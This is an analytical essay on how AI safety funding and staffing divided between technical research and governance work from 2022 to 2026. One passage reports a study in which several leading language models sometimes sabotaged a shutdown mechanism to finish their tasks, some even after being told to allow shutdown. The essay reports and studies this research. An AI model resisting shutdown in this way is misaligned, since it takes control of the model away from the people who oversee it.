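Government funding was larger, at about $339m of the $764m in itemised grants by the compiler's count, nearly all of it since 2023. Britain's institute and its research programmes make up $159m of the government money, and a separate British agency, ARIA, another $74m. Much of the government money is announced budget rather than money spent. It also doesn't appear in the governance series, because the compiler put the British taskforce under field-building and the Canadian and Australian institutes under evaluations, which count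 as technical. Counting government institutes as governance would give a very different balance from the same data.

### Are evaluations technical work?

Evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, are the hardest work to classify. Running them takes machine-learning skill, but companies and governments use the results to decide whether a model is safe to release and what rules should apply to it.

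Counting evaluations as governance rather than technical work would cut Open Philanthropy's technical total for 2024 by about two-thirds. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28m in technical grants for that year in Open Philanthropy's grants database, of which 68 per cent, or about $19m, paid for evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants came from a single call for proposals to build better tests of language models. Other technical work had received $62.1m in 2022 and $43.4m in 2023, and was on course for $10.8m in 2024, a fall of 83 per cent in two years.

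These figures are rough because the analysis took a few hours, relied mostly on the names of grants, and included a projection for the rest of 2024. According to Berger, Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50m to technical research in 2024, including about $25m for benchmarks. The remaining $25m or so is around 60 per cent below the 2022 figure, rather than 83 per cent. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of technical work. The analysis's total for 2023 was $43.4m even without evaluations, compared with $24.6m in the LessWrong dataset.

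Both accounts agree that money for technical work other than evaluations fell sharply. Berger considered the overall rate of technical spending a mistake, writing that it had been "too slow" and that Open Philanthropy was now "playing catchup". Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire senior staff, and because it was disappointed with earlier technical grants, it had been slow to notice that better models were making the research more productive. Researchers could now test some long-predicted dangers on real systems, such as whether a model would act to avoid retraining.

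*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* also warned that evaluations might show exactly when dangerous systems appear without stopping anyone from building them or making anyone act. This is a fair objection to evaluations that nobody uses, but Berger reported that the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks to check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with creating pandemics. The safety benefit then depends on what those institutions do with a bad result, so money spent on evaluations is worth more if someone else is working on the rules.

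### MIRI turns to policy and FHI closes

MIRI had put mathematics first in 2013. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably come before research. MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood such systems far better. If governments would not go that far, it wanted them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the legal powers and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

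MIRI had lost hope in technical solutions. Nate Soares, then its executive director, had written in December 2020 that the research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed". The institute also thought that most alignment research elsewhere avoided the hardest parts of the problem. Politics had begun to look slightly more promising. In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and his article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. Later that year Bourgon attended a forum in the United States Senate, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday. Bourgon still considered policy very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

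One of Bourgon's colleagues dissented in a note to the announcement, arguing that research remained MIRI's comparative advantage in the medium to long term and that regulators needed technical work on safety standards, such as how to measure whether a system meets one. Over the next one to three years, the colleague expected more from persuading AI companies and building a scientific consensus than from regulation. MIRI had cited comparative advantage as a reason for choosing mathematics in 2013, and the argument still had force because the institute had recruited people for technical ability rather than political skill. But that advantage would matter little if the research could not succeed in time, as Bourgon believed. A commenter on the EA Forum predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging people from technical work.

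The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring in 2020, and late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. This was an administrative decision by the university, so it is not evidence that strategy research had stopped being useful or that donors had abandoned it. The closure did little damage to governance research because GovAI had left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation.

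FHI's closure removed the main home of macrostrategy, where researchers could spend years on questions that no government or company had asked. Strategy research survived in narrower forms. Epoch AI tracks trends in computing power and model performance, and the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Open Philanthropy's governance team was still funding "strategic analysis" in 2024, alongside national policy, company self-governance, international coordination and training. Much of this work is forecasting, which helps people choose what to do but covers only part of what Nick Bostrom had wanted from strategy. He had wanted it above all to search for crucial considerations.

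### The institutions in late 2026

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. The British institute has a budget of about £50m a year, more than Open Philanthropy committed to technical research in 2024. In keeping with its new name, it reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a test that involves attacking a computer network in 32 steps.

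Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, a name it said reflected its work with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Berger had put the share of its money from funders other than Good Ventures, its main one, at about 15 per cent in 2024. Its approach to AI no longer follows the division between governance and technical research very closely. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Emily Oehlsen, sorts the work into visibility (knowing what AI systems can do), safeguards and capacity. Visibility includes evaluations and forecasting. Safeguards include technical methods for detecting bad behaviour as well as laws such as California's SB 53, a later and milder bill than the one the governor vetoed. In 2020 the funder had found few policy goals that it was confident would help. Berger and Oehlsen still stress how uncertain the subject is and oppose regulation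 that does little about the worst risks, but they now name particular bills and standards that they consider valuable.

Coefficient Giving committed $168m to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351m in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1bn in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352m in August 2026. The 2024 figure is more than three times the $50m that Berger reported for technical research, mainly because it covers more kinds of work. Governance is not among the three areas named, so these totals cannot show whether technical work is again ahead of governance.

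Governance institutions have gained powers they lacked in 2023. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026).

Outside evaluators also work inside the leading companies, under voluntary agreements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI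 can remove confidential information and ask for delays. The work requires technical skill, but Anthropic compares the evaluators' role to that of bank examiners, whom regulators station inside large banks.

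## Headcounts since 2022 and the argument over what is neglected

Grant records miss people whom companies, governments and universities pay from their own budgets. Headcounts can include them, but nobody has taken a census of the field. Each of the main estimates comes from one person who listed organisations and worked out, mostly from public staff pages, how many people at each were doing relevant work.

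### The 2022 counts

In *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (January 2022), Sam Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for AI's very long-term effects. He divided the field into strategy research, tactics research (how to reach the goals that strategy sets), policy development, advocacy, implementation by officials or companies, and field-building. He wanted to say how much effort went into each but did not have time, and later counts do not use his categories.

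Stephen McAleese made a fuller estimate that September. He listed organisations and estimated the full-time researchers at each from staff pages, publication records, LinkedIn and enquiries. He then went through the people who had posted over six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical research, and added about 80 technical people who didn't work for any listed organisation, most of them independent researchers and students. His table had 277 technical and 86 non-technical people, which he rounded to 300 and 100.

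He gave ranges of 99 to 558 for technical work and 41 to 203 for non-technical work. He added up the lowest plausible figure for every organisation, and then the highest. The true total would be near either end only if he had erred in the same direction almost every time, so the ranges are wider than ordinary counting errors would justify. But they don't account for organisations he had missed.

An early version of the table had 93 non-technical people, and a commenter on the EA Forum argued for about 55. He wrote that two of the organisations had no full-time non-technical researchers and that CSET, the Georgetown centre, was not focused on AI safety. McAleese removed those two organisations and cut several other figures, but he kept CSET at ten people because about half of its 20 or more publications that year seemed to concern AI governance. The commenter had heard that well under ten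 people there focused on safety. Much of the uncertainty in these figures comes from this disagreement over who counts as working on AI safety.

### The change by 2025

McAleese repeated the exercise in September 2025 and got about 600 technical and 500 non-technical people.

| | Technical | Non-technical | Non-technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, McAleese | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| 2022, with the commenter's figure | 300 | 55 | 15% |
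| 2025, McAleese | 600 | 500 | 45% |

Technical work doubled in three years, growing 26 per cent a year. Non-technical work grew fivefold in the same period, or 71 per cent a year. If it started from 55 people, it grew ninefold, or about 109 per cent a year.

The annual growth rate of 109 per cent is too high because it is based on a strict count for 2022 and a loose one for 2025. If the commenter's standard removed the same proportion of people in both years, the 2025 count would be 275. Growth would again be 71 per cent a year, and the non-technical share would rise from 15 to 31 per cent. The share therefore roughly doubled by either standard, but in 2025 it could have been between just under a third and nearly a half.

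McAleese also searched more widely the second time. His 2025 list has 489 non-technical people before rounding, and sorting them by organisation shows where the increase came from:

| Organisations on the 2025 list | People in 2022 | People in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 that were also in the 2022 table | 76 | 166 |
| 10 founded before 2022 but not in that table | not counted | 107 |
| 23 that began this work in 2022 or later | not counted | 216 |

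The 12 organisations in both tables grew by about 30 per cent a year, not much faster than technical work. The 107 people in the second row work at places such as the Ada Lovelace Institute in London and the AI Now Institute in New York, which were already active in 2022, so most of them reflect better coverage rather than growth. Without them, the unrounded count rises from 86 to 382, which is growth of 64 per cent a year instead of 78. The technical list also became broader, so its growth is overstated too.

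Most of the remaining increase came from new organisations. The European AI Office and the British and American institutes, all government bodies, employ 85 of the 216 people in the last row. Governance therefore caught up largely because governments and new groups entered the field, much less because existing institutes hired faster.

### Errors in the counts

McAleese also drew curves of the field's growth since 2010, but they cannot show the balance in earlier years because his 2025 model gives each organisation its present staff for every year since it was founded. The model puts GovAI at 40 people in 2018, when GovAI's own report listed five full-time researchers, and Google DeepMind at 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. Its total for 2015 is about 50 technical people. A commenter who had been around that year thought this was too high and guessed 30 at most, and McAleese agreed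 that it was too high.

This method understates growth, especially for organisations that expanded quickly. One LessWrong reader concluded from the post that governance had been growing more slowly than technical safety, even in the previous three years, but McAleese's two counts suggest that governance grew faster.

Some institutes have a much wider remit than AI safety. McAleese counted 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of them did work relevant to the governance of very powerful AI. Other figures were too low. McAleese counted 10 technical staff at Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, while a member of the centre put the number at about 18. McAleese's non-technical list also leaves out RAND, a large American think tank that has published research on whether AI could cause human extinction.

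The largest problem with these headcounts is company staff. For 2025 McAleese counted 15 technical and 10 governance people at OpenAI, and 40 technical people but nobody in governance at Anthropic. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that four AI companies had about 373 full-time safety staff, 3.4 per cent of a workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of them were at OpenAI, compared with McAleese's 25, and only two or three were at xAI. Olson may have included a wider range of safety jobs, and the two counts are six months apart. But if the extra 175 people at OpenAI all did technical work, the non-technical share in 2025 would fall from 45 to 39 per cent.

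The non-technical total also does not show how many people do strategy research. Four organisations on the list mainly do this research: Epoch AI, AI Impacts, the AI Futures Project and Forethought. Together they have 36 people, about 7 per cent of the total. Some staff at GovAI, Open Philanthropy and the universities do similar work, but the list does not count them separately. Non-technical work could therefore grow fivefold while strategy research grew very little.

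### Is alignment easier than expected?

Some arguments for moving more effort into governance did not rely on headcounts. *Safety-concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, posted on the EA Forum in June 2024, argued that much alignment research also makes AI more capable, that outsiders cannot work on the most advanced models, and that a company racing its rivals might not adopt a safeguard even if someone found one. It recommended PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international moratorium on frontier AI.

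A supporter added that alignment had turned out harder than people thought. Another commenter asked for evidence and thought alignment was proving "a great deal easier" than people had expected in 2015. He said earlier writers had expected a capable system to resist being shut down, because it cannot achieve its goal once it is off. But language models that could reason, make simple plans and explain what shutdown meant did not resist it unless someone prompted them to.

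One reply was that these models could barely pursue goals, so the older arguments did not apply to them yet. Later tests support that reply. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gave models a series of simple tasks and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. They reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) that several leading models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the tasks, some even when instructed to allow the shutdown. In some versions of the test, a model sabotaged the mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time.

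The set-up was artificial, and the models were protecting a trivial task rather than pursuing a long-term plan to survive. But the commenter's main evidence was that useful models do not resist shutdown by default, and that is no longer true of all of them.

The implications for the division of effort are less clear. Another participant pointed out that there can be reasons to favour governance whether alignment is hard or easy. If it is hard, governments may need to give researchers more time to solve it, and if it is easy, the remaining dangers are mostly political. The commenter who thought it easy accepted this, but said that the difficulty of alignment affects which governance work is most useful, with ways to delay AI mattering most if alignment is hard and preventing misuse and war mattering more if it is easy.

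### How much attention does governance get?

In April 2025 Severin Seehrich and Benjamin Schmidt asked *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance and outreach?* (LW is LessWrong). They cited MIRI's turn to policy and the danger that people could gradually lose influence over the economy and government even to AI systems that do what they are told. They also thought sceptics underestimated how receptive politicians were. The campaign group ControlAI had got 60 meetings by sending unsolicited emails to members of the British parliament, and 20 of the politicians it met signed a statement on extinction risk.

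Seehrich and Schmidt called this a conversion rate of 33 per cent. The rate covers only politicians who had agreed to meet, and they were probably more sympathetic than the rest. Signing a statement is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a law. Still, 20 signatures from a campaign with no existing political contacts are some evidence that advocacy was easier than people had assumed.

A commenter disputed that LessWrong neglected governance. In a sample of the site's AI posts, he classified 34 per cent as clearly relevant to governance and another 12 per cent as possibly relevant. A co-author counted 12 to 15 per cent, judging the same posts by their titles. The commenter had included any post that bore on policy, such as a news digest with a section on legislation, while the co-author wanted posts mainly about policy.

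Neither figure is a good measure of how many people do governance work. A friend of one author suggested that many of the most able people had already moved into governance and had little reason to post on LessWrong. If so, forum posts underrepresent governance work compared with technical research, because technical researchers often post there.

### Researchers and advocates

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe made the most detailed argument based on a headcount, about the balance between research and advocacy within governance. He estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time-equivalent governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. He based the count on websites, LinkedIn profiles and job titles, and divided managers and support staff according to what their organisations did. He left out government employees, most professors, technical researchers and field-builders.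 Readers cannot easily check the count because he did not publish the list, as some organisations prefer not to be known for working on AI safety.

Green-Lowe also had a stake in the answer. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. The field's usual donors had declined to fund it, and he was warning that it would close within 30 days. It did close, and according to a later account the causes were its own hiring mistakes and donors' preference for research. He had left the centre's ten staff out of the count because he expected them to lose their jobs. If all ten were advocates, including them would have lowered the ratio to 3.1 to 1.

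He argued that governance research only helps if somebody uses it. He treated changing the law as the central task, with persuading legislators one step away, drafting bills two, commenting on proposals three, and general theory four. A useful paper makes each advocate a little more effective, he reasoned, so it is worth much less with 56 advocates than with thousands. He had met people in congressional offices who did not know basic facts about AI, and thought more conversations would help them more than more papers.

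Green-Lowe's argument is a good one for research that only advocates read, but officials and companies also use governance research directly, and he left them out of the count. McAleese estimates that the European AI Office alone has about as many people working on AI governance as Green-Lowe found advocates in the whole United States. One reader also doubted that the field had good enough answers yet, and more advocates would strengthen the push for whatever they asked for, including a bad law.

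Another reader on LessWrong defended technical research. He argued that AI companies want safe products and would probably adopt an affordable solution to alignment, whereas advocates have to defeat an industry that can raise hundreds of billions of dollars. He added that people who are good at AI research are rarely good at advocacy, so moving researchers into advocacy would achieve little. Green-Lowe replied that he had no complaint about technical research and was comparing only governance research with governance advocacy, and the reader agreed.

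### What a low count can show

An extra person does more good in a smaller field only if other things are equal. The usual argument from neglectedness assumes that each doubling of a field's workforce adds equal progress. One more person then adds about k/n, where n is the number of people in the field and k measures how much good a doubling does. In 2022 there were 300 technical and 100 non-technical people, so if k were the same for both kinds of work, an extra non-technical person would have done three times as much good as an extra technical one. By 2025 the headcounts were 600 and 500, and the ratio had fallen to 1.2. With those headcounts, an extra technical person would do more good if a doubling of technical work did 25 per cent more good than a doubling of non-technical work.

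The headcounts were therefore a fairly strong reason to favour governance in 2022 but only a weak one in 2025. They don't measure k, which depends on how much good each kind of work can do.

In mid-2026 the head of CeSIA, a French AI safety think tank, argued that political will was now scarcer than research, because companies were not using safety practices that already existed. As evidence, he offered scores from SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. Anthropic scored highest, at 35 per cent, while a company that combined the best practices found across the industry would have scored 59 per cent. He wanted at least as many advocates as researchers in American governance work, and perhaps three times as many. He acknowledged that his own organisation does this kind of work.

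The gap between 35 and 59 per cent is better evidence than a headcount because it shows that companies could be safer without new research, though not that more advocates would close the gap. He also cited Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had estimated that a strong international agreement would cut the risk of AI taking over from about 45 per cent to 7 per cent. Greenblatt replied that he now expected a much smaller reduction, which would depend on how well governments carried out the agreement. His newer estimate for the agreement was 19 per cent.

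### Trainees and automation in 2026

So many people are now entering the field that the 2025 counts could soon be obsolete. A review of AI safety hiring, based on material collected in late April 2026, forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships that year, about twice McAleese's total for the whole field. Many of them will not stay. MATS, one of the more prestigious programmes, reports that 80 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but the share is probably lower for shorter and remote programmes.

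The fellowships are mostly for technical research. The review found 15 to 20 governance programmes, and its rough guess is that they produce several hundred graduates a year. Unless many technical fellows move into policy, the new arrivals will make the field more technical than it was in 2025. Several programmes of both kinds left places unfilled despite having plenty of applicants.

Organisations were short of experienced people who could supervise the newcomers. METR had 35 staff in August 2026, compared with 31 in McAleese's 2025 table, and offered salaries of up to $503,000. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed and wanted to be many times larger, but could not find enough suitable people, according to a Chinese report of the interview (金融界, *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, 2026). METR's small headcount therefore does not show that another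 junior applicant would achieve much there.

AI systems may also take over some of the research. The head of CeSIA expects them to speed up technical safety work and some governance research, but not the work of getting people to agree. If he is right, the amount of technical research will depend on computing power as well as staff.

Headcounts would then measure technical effort less well than they measure advocacy, where much of the work is winning the trust of particular officials. A technical team of ten that directs many AI agents might do more research than a team of a hundred did in 2022. One more person on that team could contribute very little if the agents can do the same work, or a great deal if the agents need someone to choose their problems and check their results.
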